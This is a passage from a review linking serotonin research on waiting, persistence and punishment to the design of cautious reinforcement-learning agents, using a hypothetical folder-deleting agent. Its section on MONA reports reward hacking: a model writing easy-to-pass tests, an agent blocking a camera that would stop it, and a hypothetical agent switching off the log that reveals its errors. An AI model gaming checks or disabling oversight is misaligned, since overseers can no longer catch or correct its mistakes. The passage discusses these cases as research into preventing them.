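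To test for cause, the group used optogenetics, in which researchers engineer chosen neurons to respond to light and then control them through an optical fiber. OIST's *Fed Up with Waiting?* describes their 2014 experiment. Five mice had to keep their noses in a hole for 3, 6 or 9 seconds to get a pellet, and on a quarter of the trials no pellet came. On those trials, the mice gave up after 12.0 seconds on average, or after 17.5 seconds if light had activated their serotonin neurons. Activating the neurons when the mice were away from the hole did not change their behavior, so the light was not simply slowing them down.

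*Activation of Dorsal Raphe Serotonergic Neurons Promotes Waiting but Is Not Reinforcing* (Fonseca, Murakami and Mainen, 2015), from another laboratory, confirmed that stimulation lengthened waiting. It also found that mice neither liked nor disliked the stimulation, which suggests that the earlier mice did not stay because it was pleasant.

All of these experiments measure how long an animal keeps waiting once it has started. A discount factor should also affect which reward the animal chooses, but the evidence on choice is weaker. In the usual test, a rat chooses between a lever that delivers one pellet at once and a lever that delivers four after a delay of up to a minute. In some studies, rats with depleted serotonin chose the single pellet more often, but two studies that depleted serotonin throughout the brain found no effect. In their review, Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that depletion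 affects waiting more than it affects choice. The group had earlier found that people discounted delayed rewards more steeply after the tryptophan-depleting drink.

### Likely rewards at unpredictable times

If serotonin sets γ, activating serotonin neurons should make mice wait longer for any delayed reward. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons* by varying the chance, amount and delay of food. As before, they measured how long mice waited on trials when no food came.

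| Chance of food | Pellets | Delay before food | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 3 s | 6.95 s | 7.89 s |
| 75% | 2 | 3 s | 7.84 s | 8.89 s |
| 50% | 1 | 3 s | 6.04 s | 6.19 s |
| 50% | 3 | 3 s | 6.60 s | 6.85 s |
| 25% | 1 | 3 s | 5.69 s | 5.67 s |
| 25% | 3 | 3 s | 6.20 s | 6.19 s |
| 75% | 1 | 6 s | 11.00 s | 12.23 s |
| 75% | 1 | 4, 6 or 8 s | 12.26 s | 14.48 s |
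| 75% | 1 | 2, 6 or 10 s | 13.51 s | 18.05 s |
| 75% | 1 | 10 s | 17.55 s | 19.40 s |

Stimulation clearly lengthened waiting when food was likely, and the effect was largest when the mice could not predict when the food would come. Stimulation had no effect when the chance of food was 25%. Only three mice were tested at 50%, and their waits rose slightly, so a small effect at that probability can't be ruled out.

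A higher discount factor, γ, does not easily explain these results. At the start of a wait, the value of waiting is the chance of food times the amount times γ raised to the delay. Three pellets at 25% and one pellet at 75% both average 0.75 pellets after the same 3 seconds, so a higher γ should raise the value of both by the same proportion. But stimulation lengthened waiting only for the single pellet at 75%. A higher γ should also have a larger effect at longer delays, but waiting increased by 12% with a fixed delay of 6 seconds and by 11% with a fixed delay of 10 seconds.

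Miyazaki and colleagues proposed instead that activating serotonin neurons makes a mouse more confident that food is coming. In their model, the mouse starts each wait with a probability p that this trial will pay, and becomes less sure as time passes without food. Let S(t) be the chance that, on a paying trial, the food would still not have arrived by time t. Bayes' rule then gives

P(food is coming) = p·S(t) / (p·S(t) + 1 − p)

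and the mouse tends to leave when this probability gets too low.

For example, suppose a mouse leaves when the probability falls to 20%, and stimulation raises p from 0.75 to 0.95, as in one of the group's simulations. The mouse then leaves when S(t) has fallen to about 8% without stimulation, and about 1.3% with it. If the arrival times the mouse expects follow a bell curve, the two departures are 0.84 standard deviations apart. Stimulation therefore adds about 0.8 seconds of waiting when the standard deviation is 1 second, and 2.5 seconds when it is 3 seconds. Moving the whole curve later delays both departures equally and leaves the extra wait unchanged, which fits the modest effect of stimulation with a fixed 10-second delay.

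The model is less successful at explaining why the effect of stimulation depends on the chance of food, because nothing in Bayes' rule implies that stimulation should work at 75% and not at 25%. Miyazaki and colleagues got this result by assuming that stimulation inflates p mostly when p is already high, and they acknowledge that the assumption is arbitrary.

If the confidence explanation is right, the stimulated mice waited longer because they had become surer of a reward, and on the trials in the table they were wrong. That makes them a poor example of restraint under uncertainty.

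The group then activated serotonin fibers in one part of the brain at a time. Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2020), in *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting*, report that activating fibers in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that helps to predict rewards, lengthened waiting in every timing test. Activating them in the medial prefrontal cortex lengthened waiting only if the timing was uncertain, and activating them in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, did not lengthen it. We would not expect such differences if serotonin broadcast a single discount factor to the whole brain. The accumbens is still relevant to patience, since activating the same fibers there in a different task made animals choose larger, later rewards more often, according to Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021), in *Serotonergic modulation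 of cognitive computations*.

By then Doya had broadened the original proposal. Doya and colleagues conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources an animal has. A higher γ is one of many sensible responses to having more time, along with slower learning, more exploration and safer choices. The broader proposal fits more of the evidence but is harder to test, because many different effects would support it.

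### Persistence without passivity

A mouse waiting at a food hole is also keeping still, so the waiting experiments can't distinguish patience from passivity. Lottem and colleagues designed a foraging task to separate them. Mice had to keep poking their noses into a port that gave water less and less often, or leave for a fresh port at the other end of the box, about three seconds away. Ten mice averaged 14.73 pokes per visit when their serotonin neurons were activated and 13.61 when they were not. Stimulation did not slow their travel between ports. In a statistical model of their decisions, stimulation reduced the chance of leaving after each unrewarded poke by a constant proportion. Lottem and colleagues concluded that serotonin makes an animal persist in what it is already doing, even when that takes effort.

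The increase in pokes was only about 8%, and there was no increase in a later experiment with a different action. In *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation*, Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024) trained mice to earn food either by waiting with their noses in a hole or by pressing a lever 8, 16, 32 or 64 times. Both tasks included trials in which no food came, however long the mice kept going. Activating serotonin neurons made all eight mice wait longer, but they spent no longer pressing the lever. In an analysis that allowed for fatigue and practice, the presses were slightly fewer and slower. Silencing the neurons in other mice shortened their waiting but did not change their pressing.

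Neither theory predicts this combination. If serotonin raised γ, the mice should have pressed longer for a delayed pellet. If it made them passive, activation should have clearly reduced pressing and silencing should have increased it. On trials without food, however, the mice kept pressing for about 49 seconds but waited for only 15. Pressing may have been rewarding in itself or may have distracted them from the delay.

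Taira and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from Lottem and colleagues'. The earlier experiment used 25 flashes of light a second, which makes the neurons fire strongly and in unison and may also release dopamine. The later one used a method that makes them fire about six times a second. Giving up also meant a shorter delay in the earlier experiment, where the next port was three seconds away, than in the later one, where the next trial took at least 20 seconds to begin. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

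The effect on movement also depends on the situation. Doya and colleagues describe an experiment in which activating dorsal raphe serotonin neurons made mice move more when hung by the tail but less in an open space. General passivity can't explain the extra movement or the extra pokes. But the evidence that serotonin supports active persistence in pursuit of a reward comes from one fairly small effect in one task.

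### Patience and caution

An engineer can make an artificial agent patient by giving it a high γ, but patience is different from caution. If the folder agent can't check first, it must either delete the folder or do nothing. When the gain and the loss would both come immediately, γ doesn't affect the choice, so a patient agent deletes as readily as an impulsive one. γ also doesn't depend on how many past cases the estimate of 0.97 is based on. Patience makes an agent hold back only when it expects to gain something by waiting, such as information or a larger reward.

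Patience does help when the harm comes late. If the chance that the folder is a duplicate is 0.85, the low end of the plausible range, and the penalty arrives ten steps after the deletion, an agent with γ = 0.9 leaves the folder alone, while one with γ below about 0.88 deletes it.

A higher γ also gives more weight to distant goals, which can favor the harmful action. Suppose the penalty is immediate again and the chance of a duplicate is still 0.85, so deleting the folder is worth −2.15 by itself. But freeing the space also allows a long job to finish fifty steps later, for a reward of 10. At γ = 0.9, that reward adds only about 0.05, and the agent leaves the folder alone. At γ = 0.99, it adds about 6.05, and the agent deletes the folder despite a 15% chance of destroying somebody's files. This may be the right decision if the job is worth 10, but if the designer has overvalued it, the agent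 with the higher γ does more damage.

Persistence has a similar drawback. The mice in Lottem and colleagues' experiment tended to leave a port when its rate of reward had fallen to their average for the session, which is roughly the best time to leave. A mouse that stays much longer misses water it could have had elsewhere. A general tendency to persist would make an agent that has started deleting the wrong files less likely to switch to something else.

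### The case for short-sighted agents

Some engineers recommend making agents less patient, partly because an agent's model of the world may be poor. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed that an agent that has learned its model from little data can earn more reward in the long run by planning with a lower γ than the one that defines its actual goal.

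An agent that plans with a learned model can overfit, mistaking accidents in its data for real patterns. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward in each state, so errors about what follows can't mislead it. As γ rises, more policies could look best depending on what the model predicts, so the agent is more likely to pick one that looks best only because the model is wrong.

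Jiang and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much the agent can lose, and it has two parts. One part comes from ignoring later rewards:

R_max × [1/(1 − γ_true) − 1/(1 − γ)]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, γ_true defines the goal, and γ is the discount factor the agent plans with. If γ_true is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, this part is 90 times R_max, out of a possible 100 times R_max. The other part comes from errors in the model, and it grows as γ rises and shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best γ for planning is therefore low at first and gets closer to γ_true as the model improves.

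This advice seems to suit the folder agent, which has only a few past cases to learn from. However, Jiang and colleagues were trying to maximize total reward, not to prevent irreversible harm. An agent that plans over two or three steps would give almost no weight to a penalty that arrives ten steps later. A designer who wants a short horizon would have to penalize the agent for the expected loss as soon as it deletes the folder.

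The second reason to make an agent short-sighted is that people may not be able to follow its long plans. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns to use early steps to set up a high score later, in a way its designers did not intend and may not notice. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages those early steps because they eventually lead to reward.

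MONA trains the agent on each step using only the immediate reward and an overseer's rating of how good the step looks for the future. Later outcomes do not affect the training of that step, so the agent in effect has a γ of 0.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the model got no credit for its tests when the program later passed, and it did not learn to do this. In another experiment, an agent in a simple simulated world was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would stop it. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes, whereas the agent trained with MONA pushed in just one.

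An agent that clears disks could learn something similar. If the designers find wrong deletions by reading a log, the agent might discover that it gets fewer penalties after switching the log off. Ordinary training would then reinforce switching it off. Under MONA, the agent's reward for that action would depend only on the overseer's rating of it, which would presumably be low.

With this method, the agent can't learn from experience that a step will help later unless the overseer sees its value. The method also doesn't prevent a single harmful step. An overseer who glances at the folder and thinks it is a duplicate will approve the deletion. If the overseer bases the ratings on how earlier plans turned out, the agent can regain some of the incentive to plan around the overseer.

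Jiang and colleagues' argument for a short horizon weakens as the agent's model improves, since a better model supports longer plans. The argument for MONA, which also favors a short horizon, gets stronger as agents become more capable, because they can find more long plans that their overseers don't understand.

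## What the serotonin signal carries: competing accounts

An engineer who wants to copy serotonin's role in restraint has to know what serotonin does, but experiments on punishment and waiting support two different answers, and neuroscientists have proposed several more. Serotonin's signal is harder to describe than dopamine's. *Fifty years on*, a 2023 review of serotonin and depression, notes that the prediction error δ accurately describes the activity of about half the neurons in one dopamine center, but finds no equally convincing description of serotonin.

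The accounts imply different designs for artificial agents. If serotonin carries an estimate of future reward, copying the signal would add little to an agent that already computes values. If serotonin sets the learning rate, copying it would help an agent learn faster after surprises but wouldn't necessarily make the agent inhibit its actions.

### Expected reward and its rate of change

In 2025, Emerson Harkin and colleagues proposed in *Nature* that serotonin neurons carry a "prospective code for value", which combines the reward an animal expects with how fast that expectation is changing. McFadden reports in *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains* that Harkin had been studying these neurons' electrical properties. He realized that puzzling recordings from other laboratories made sense if the neurons responded to changes, such as the start of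 a signal for reward or the end of a punishment.

The neurons behave this way because a slow negative feedback makes their response to a constant input fade. In a simplified version, the feedback subtracts a running average of the neuron's own recent output:

output = V − (average recent output)

Suppose a cue raises the value V from 0 to 1. The output jumps to 1 and then settles at 0.5, where it equals its own average. If a series of shocks instead holds V at −1, the output settles at −0.5, below the neuron's resting rate. When the shocks end, V returns to 0 and the output jumps to +0.5, then fades.

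A burst of firing around a shock could therefore mean that the worst is over, which weakens one kind of evidence for the theory that serotonin predicts punishment. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* (Cohen et al., 2015) had already reported a pattern that the theory does not predict. In 23 serotonin neurons, firing was highest after a cue for reward, lower after a neutral cue and lowest after a cue for punishment.

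The firing of serotonin neurons is only an indirect measure of serotonin release, because many of these neurons also release glutamate, and their terminals can change how much serotonin they release without any change in firing. Spring and Nautiyal (2024), in *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, measured serotonin release itself in part of the striatum. Release began to rise about two seconds before a mouse drank evaporated milk, and rose further for richer milk.

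Harkin's group then looked for the value code in individual neurons. *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons* analyzes recordings of 37 neurons in five mice. An odor signaled a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of water, and the chance changed without warning every 20 to 70 trials. Most of the neurons fired more when rewards had been frequent, typically over the last hundred trials or so, or 10 to 20 minutes.

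The evidence that the signal carries value is fairly thin. The value model's squared errors were only about 5% smaller than those of a model in which each neuron fired at a constant rate. The mice also got less thirsty during each session, which is hard to distinguish from a slow change in value. An analysis assigned about 48% of the neurons to value and 42% to thirst, with wide margins of error on both. The mice's licking depended mostly on the last few rewards, and thirst accounted for nearly all of its slower changes. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the mice used the slow value signal to decide how much to lick.

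### Learning faster after surprises

The mice in that analysis came from an earlier study, *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty* (2022), by Grossman, Bari and Cohen, who argued instead that the neurons' activity tracks uncertainty and that the brain uses this uncertainty to set the learning rate α. In a second task, mice chose between two water sources whose chances of giving water changed over time. When the researchers temporarily silenced the serotonin neurons, the mice's learning changed as the study's model predicted for an animal that could no longer adjust its learning rate.

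An adjustable α is useful because the best setting depends on how much the animal already knows. If a probability never changes, the best simple estimate of it is the average of all past cases, so the nth case should move the estimate by 1/n of the error. After ten thousand cases, a new one hardly moves the estimate. But if the probability has just changed, most of those cases are out of date and α should go back up.

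Suppose the folder agent bases its estimate of 0.97 on ten thousand past cases, and its next two deletions are both wrong. The chance of that is 0.03 × 0.03, or about 1 in 1,100, so something has probably changed. With α at 1/10,000, the estimate stays at about 0.97 and the agent continues to delete. If the surprise raises α to 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.87 after the first error and 0.79 after the second. Both are below the break-even chance of 0.952, so the agent stops deleting. Faster learning restrains the agent here, but only after it has destroyed something. A run of good surprises would make the same agent more willing to delete.

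Direct stimulation gives this account some support. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* reports that activating serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe can make mice learn faster from the outcomes of their choices, an effect apparent after long gaps between trials. Matias, Lottem and colleagues (2017), in *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility*, found that the neurons responded to outcomes both better and worse than predicted. A learning signal should respond to both, since either kind of error is a reason to revise an estimate.

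Uncertainty that comes from random noise is no reason to learn faster, however. In *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making*, people judged the direction of moving dots, and serotonin in the caudate, part of the striatum, tracked how uncertain the motion was. That uncertainty came from random noise in the display, so the result fits a signal of uncertainty better than one that sets the learning rate α.

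### Changing policy as rewards become scarce

Animals also have to decide which rewards are worth the time. In *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy*, Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026) studied this with 27 people in a powerful brain scanner. The participants played a game in which they came across bronze, silver and gold medallions worth 5, 10 and 50 points. They could let each one pass or pursue it, which took about as long as another encounter. Gold made up half of the encounters in rich periods and a sixth in poor ones, bronze the reverse, and silver always a third. Nobody told the participants when a period changed.

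Whether silver is worth pursuing depends on the alternatives. Suppose an encounter takes one unit of time and a pursuit takes another.

| Period | Points per unit of time, gold only | Points per unit of time, gold and silver |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| Poor | 7.1 | 7.8 |

A player should therefore pursue silver in poor periods and skip it in rich ones. The participants shifted toward this strategy, mostly by pursuing silver more often as a poor period went on. Activity in the dorsal raphe changed when a participant treated silver differently from the last time it appeared. The change went in one direction when people began to pursue silver in a poor period, and in the opposite direction when they began to reject it in a rich one. It did not occur when people changed their minds about bronze, which they seemed to do at random.

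Priestley and colleagues conclude that the dorsal raphe's effect on behavior "is not reducible to behavioural inhibition", since part of the signal accompanied a decision to act. But the scanner can't separate serotonin neurons from their neighbors in the region or show that the activity caused the changes in policy.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025), provides causal evidence. Four monkeys alternated between periods of high and low motivation, and dorsal raphe activity was distinctive when they moved from high to low. Disrupting the region with ultrasound made the monkeys less sensitive to how plentiful rewards were around them. The monkeys pursued more opportunities when rewards were plentiful, whereas people became choosier. If both results reflect the same function, the dorsal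 raphe helps change behavior when the supply of rewards changes, but its activity doesn't determine whether the animal does more or less.

### Persisting, exploring and disengaging

A neighboring cell group, the median raphe nucleus, also supplies serotonin to the forebrain. Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025), in *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, gave mice 20 new objects and used a statistical model to sort their behavior into three states. The mice either stayed with one object, moved quickly between several, or ignored them all. The researchers then manipulated three types of cell in the median raphe with light:

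- Suppressing neurons that release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, made mice stay with one object almost the whole time.
- Activating neurons that release glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, made them explore.
- Serotonin neurons had to be active for the mice to engage with a task at all.

When a signal associated with bad outcomes arrived from the lateral habenula, another brain region, it suppressed the serotonin neurons and the mice disengaged. This is nearly the opposite of what the inhibition theory predicts. Only 5% to 10% of median raphe neurons release serotonin, so an experiment that affected the whole nucleus would provide little evidence about serotonin itself.

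The two nuclei may even have opposing effects. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which activating serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe had rewarding effects, while manipulating those in the median raphe had aversive ones. Fonseca and colleagues, by contrast, had found that mice neither liked nor disliked stimulation of the dorsal raphe. A drug that changes serotonin throughout the brain affects both nuclei.

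### What the human drug studies show together

In *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025) combined 39 placebo-controlled experiments that raised or lowered serotonin in healthy volunteers. They expressed each effect as the difference between drug and placebo, divided by the spread of scores. An effect of 0.35 means that about 64% of people on the drug would score above the placebo average, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect. They reversed the sign for experiments that lowered serotonin, so every figure describes the effect of more serotonin.

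| Measure | Effect of more serotonin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reward measures | 0.02 | −0.33 to 0.36 |
| All punishment measures | 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Discounting of delayed rewards | −0.35 | −0.67 to −0.02 |
| Learning from, or sensitivity to, punishment | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.59 |
| Aversive Pavlovian effects (six within-subject studies) | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.53 |

The negative figure for discounting means that people with more serotonin were more willing to wait for a larger reward. This is the best human evidence for Doya's proposal that serotonin raises γ, although the interval only just excludes zero. The figure for punishment fits the older idea that serotonin is dopamine's opponent. It fits less well with the idea that serotonin controls learning speed in general, because serotonin should then affect learning from rewards too. The pooled experiments showed no such effect,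 but their results on reward learning varied widely.

The last row, on Pavlovian reactions to predicted punishment, is the most relevant to inhibition. Mkrtchian and colleagues found no clear effect when they pooled all the usable studies of this kind. They left out three studies that did not report enough information to be combined with the rest. The positive result comes from an analysis of only the six studies that tested the same people on drug and placebo. This design is more sensitive because it removes differences between people, but a result that appears only in a subset of studies is weaker evidence than one from the whole set.

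Results also varied between experiments by more than chance would explain. This heterogeneity was substantial for the overall reward and punishment measures, reward learning and the aversive Pavlovian effects. When Mkrtchian and colleagues removed outliers, the overall effect on punishment rose to 0.32 and its interval no longer included zero. The punishment finding is therefore fragile, because it depends on whether a few unusual studies are included.

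Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tasks, which differ between laboratories and often measure an individual's tendencies unreliably. Some may come from combining how fast people learn from punishments with how strongly they respond to them. In the few studies that separated the two, more serotonin made people learn faster but respond less strongly, and the weaker response matches what Colwell and colleagues found with fenfluramine. Reversing the sign of the depletion studies also assumes that lowering serotonin has the opposite effect of raising it. The averages depend heavily on that assumption because most of the serotonin experiments used the tryptophan-free drink to lower it.

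Animal experiments suggest that the timing and location of serotonin changes also matter. Badripour and Kim (2026), in *Causal links between serotonin dynamics and cued fear learning*, reviewed studies in which rodents learned that a tone predicts a shock. A single dose of a serotonin-raising antidepressant shortly before training tended to make the animals freeze more when they later heard the tone. Three weeks of citalopram, one such drug, reduced freezing if given before training but slowed recovery from fear if given afterward. Activating serotonin fibers in the amygdala increased freezing, but activating the serotonin neurons that project to the orbitofrontal cortex did not change it. These studies support a link between serotonin and Pavlovian inhibition, at least in the amygdala and nearby regions.

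### Passivity as the default

In research on learned helplessness, which began in the 1960s, animals received shocks that they could not stop. When they were later put in a different place where they could easily escape, many didn't try. Animals that had been able to stop the same shocks escaped normally. The original explanation, which *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* restates, was that the helpless animals had learned that nothing they did made a difference.

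Steven Maier and Martin Seligman, who had developed this explanation, reversed it in a 2016 review. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) summarizes the revised account. Prolonged shock by itself strongly activates serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, which produces passivity and fear. If the animal can act to stop the shock, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect that it has control and weaken the raphe's response. Passivity is therefore the default under prolonged stress, and what the animal learns is that it has control.

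Prolonged stress triggers this passivity without any learned prediction about what an action will do, so it is not learned inhibition. But the two can look the same. An agent that has failed at many tasks might stop deleting folders, and its designers might mistake this for caution. They could test this by giving it a folder that it can open and confirm is a duplicate. A cautious agent would check the folder and delete it, while a helpless one would leave it alone. The helpless agent would stay helpless because it never tries the action that would show it has control.

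### What a designer can take from serotonin

Several lessons hold whichever account is right, because they concern learning algorithms. The reflex in Dayan and Huys's simulation would stop any program with the same rules from learning about dangers. A higher γ makes an agent more willing to wait for a check, whether or not serotonin sets γ in the brain.

In each account, something the animal has learned about its situation changes how it behaves or learns across many choices, as well as which action looks best at a given moment. A designer could reasonably let an agent's caution vary in the same way instead of fixing it for every task. But the accounts differ on which quantity should control the agent's caution, and on whether more of it should raise or lower that caution.

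More specific designs each depend on one account. A separate module that stops the agent when it predicts punishment is based on the Pavlovian account, which the rodent studies and some of the human studies support. An agent that becomes less selective when rewards are scarce is based on the policy account, and this design could be less safe. Suppose deleting the folder is worth 0.37 and takes a minute. The agent skips the folder if its other work earns 0.5 a minute but deletes it if that work earns only 0.2, even though the chance of destroying somebody's files is 3% in both cases.

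This research gives less support than a designer might expect for holding back because of uncertainty. In the learning-rate account, uncertainty makes an animal learn faster, while in the Pavlovian theory, predicted harm makes it stop. Matias and colleagues come closest to joining the two by proposing that serotonin helps animals adapt to change through both inhibition and faster learning. An agent built on that idea would stop deleting after an unexpected loss and quickly revise its estimate of the value of deleting. It would still delete the first unfamiliar folder if that estimate was high enough, because nothing would yet have surprised it.

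## Agents with a separate system for learning about punishment

A designer who wants an agent to stop when it predicts punishment has to give it a way to predict punishment separately from reward. Most reinforcement learning programs don't have one. They treat a punishment as a negative reward and add it to the other rewards, so without discounting, losing 5 now and gaining 6 later counts the same as gaining 1. This works for money, but not for damage that ends the agent's learning or for a loss that no gain can make up for, such as losing the only copy of somebody's photographs.

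An agent should find rewards in as few steps as possible but also avoid too much damage while it is still learning. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the safety-efficiency dilemma in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. If later gains can cancel early losses, the agent has little reason to be careful at the start.

Combining reward and punishment into a single sum also loses information. A room with food worth 3 and a shock worth −1 has the same value as a room with food worth 2 and no shock. In their review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2026) argue that a separate memory of punishment preserves the information about the shock, because later rewards, however large, cannot overwrite it.

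### Fear weighted by surprise

The agent that Mahajan and colleagues built combines an instrumental learner with a Pavlovian fear system. The instrumental learner uses Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value Q for each action in each state. Suppose action a in state s brings reward R and leads to state s′. Then

δ = R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) + α·δ

The "max" means the agent values the next state by the best action available there. R includes punishments as negative numbers, so this half of the agent uses a single sum of rewards and punishments.

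The fear system looks only at punishment, p = −min(R, 0). A reward of 1 gives p = 0, and a punishment of −0.1 gives p = 0.1. The system learns how much punishment to expect from each state onward:

V_p(s) becomes V_p(s) + α·[p + γ·V_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

It does not learn what to do about the punishment. Its reaction is built in, as a set of withdrawal actions that lead away from harm. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly fear favors these actions:

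strength of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω)·Q(s, a) + ω·V_p(s)

strength of any other action = (1 − ω)·Q(s, a)

The agent then picks an action at random, with stronger actions more likely. Suppose that advancing toward a goal has a Q of 0.5, stepping back has a Q of 0.3, and the state's V_p is 0.4. At ω = 0.1, advancing has a strength of 0.45 and stepping back has a strength of 0.31, so the agent is more likely to advance. At ω = 0.5, the strengths are 0.25 and 0.35, so the agent is more likely to step back, as it is whenever ω is above 1/3.

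A designer can fix ω or let it vary with the size of the agent's recent prediction errors. Mahajan and colleagues' flexible version tracks this size with a running average, Ω, which psychologists call Pearce-Hall associability.

Ω becomes (1 − α_Ω·α)·Ω + α_Ω·α·|δ|

ω = κ·Ω, up to a maximum of 1

Unfamiliar surroundings produce large prediction errors, which increase ω, the weight given to fear. As the agent's predictions improve, ω falls and the instrumental learner takes over. The main simulation used α = 0.1, α_Ω = 0.6 and κ = 6.5.

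The average ignores the sign of the error, so good surprises also make the agent more fearful. In the simulations, ω starts at zero, so the agent has no caution before its first surprise. Stepping on a painful square worth −0.1 then raises ω to about 0.04, whereas reaching a goal worth 1 for the first time adds about 0.39.

### Too much fear costs safety as well as speed

In the main simulation, the agent had to cross a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, painful squares gave a penalty of 0.1, and one move in ten went sideways by chance. Each episode lasted until the agent reached the goal. Mahajan and colleagues added up the pain and the steps over 1,000 episodes and averaged the totals over ten runs.

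They compared fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Raising the weight ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the total pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures, because it avoided pain so strongly that it neglected the goal, which prolonged the episode. With the flexible weight, the agent accumulated almost as little pain as at 0.5 and took far fewer steps.

The flexible ω fell during training but settled at 0.42 instead of zero because the random sideways moves kept surprising the agent. This surprise is aleatoric, so more experience could not reduce it. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that associability cannot distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. An agent therefore stays fearful in a place it understands well if chance plays a large part there.

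The comparison also gives the flexible agent an advantage, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best α_Ω and κ in each environment but tried only three fixed weights here. A fixed weight chosen with equal care might have performed nearly as well. They claim only that suitable settings exist. Better evidence for flexibility comes from a further simulation, in which they moved the goal to a different corner halfway through training. The flexible agent found the new location efficiently, while the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 stayed rigid.

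The agent's withdrawal actions came from earlier training in the same grid, with punishments only. One reviewer objected that an agent would have to encounter a lot of danger during this training. The reported pain totals cover only the 1,000 episodes afterward. Mahajan and colleagues regard the earlier training as a stand-in for evolution, and they report similar results when the agent learned its withdrawal actions during the task instead of beforehand.

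Two other mazes show how a constant level of fear affects learning. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the right arm to a reward of 1, but the path to the larger reward crossed painful squares with penalties totaling at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. With more fear, the agent went right less often and learned less about the value of the squares leading to the larger reward.

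Mahajan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because fear limited the loss the agent would accept for a later gain. The agent is right to stay away if the 0.5 stands for damage that no reward can repair, but if the numbers are right, the fearful agent just earns less reward.

The second maze had three routes with different amounts of pain. Raising the fixed ω up to 0.7 made the agent safer. Above 0.7, both pain and steps could increase. The agent tried to stay on painless squares while it searched for the goal, and the longer it searched, the more often a random sideways move could put it on a painful one.

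In a simulation of chronic pain, the agent started in the middle of a grid and had an extra action, staying still, which left it in a painful state. With constant fear, it often failed to leave before the episode ended at 100 steps, whereas the flexible agent overcame its fear and reached the goal. A designer who uses stopping as a fallback action assumes that stopping is safe, which was false in this simulation.

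Part of the slowdown may come from giving the agent a learned fear of bad outcomes without a matching attraction to good ones. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), simulated navigating agents learned Pavlovian values for good places as well as bad ones. They reached a competent policy far earlier than agents with only instrumental learning and also kept a safe distance from areas without a GPS signal.

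### An experiment with jellyfish and shocks

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in people. Twenty-eight volunteers wore virtual reality headsets and met jellyfish of four colors, one at a time, over 240 trials. They could touch each jellyfish or pull their hand back, and either response could bring a painful electric shock. Touching was the right response to one color and withdrawing was the right response to another, and the right response avoided a shock 80% of the time. The other two colors gave shocks half the time whatever people did. After 120 trials, these two also became controllable, one by touching and the other by withdrawing.

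If fear has a flexible weight, people should withdraw too readily, especially while the outcomes are hard to predict. In direct tests, people's bias toward withdrawing just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504) and did not detectably shrink as the outcomes became more controllable (p = 0.76).

The support comes instead from comparing four models of people's choices. Each model's score estimates how badly it would predict new data, so a lower score is better.

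| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Learning from shocks only | 8,201.5 |
| Adding a constant tendency to touch or withdraw | 7,960.0 |
| Adding fear with a fixed weight | 7,947.8 |
| Making the weight flexible | 7,863.8 |

Adding fear with a fixed weight improved the score by only 12 points, and making the weight flexible improved it by another 84. The models ranked in the same order when the test also included predicting reaction times.

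However, the outcomes only became more predictable during the session, so fear that faded with practice might explain the results about as well. Mahajan and colleagues agree that a stricter test would also need colors that became less predictable. The volunteers' only incentive in the task was to avoid shocks, so the experiment did not test whether people trade safety against reward as the simulated agent does.

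### The objections of a reviewer

The journal *eLife* published three reviews with the first version of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision making*. One reviewer suspected that an ordinary Q-learner with larger punishments would behave the same way, which would make the separate fear system unnecessary. Mahajan and colleagues had not run that comparison. In the final version, they accept that a single system might do as well and no longer argue that the fear system is necessary. They suggest that this system may be how the brain implements sensitivity to punishment.

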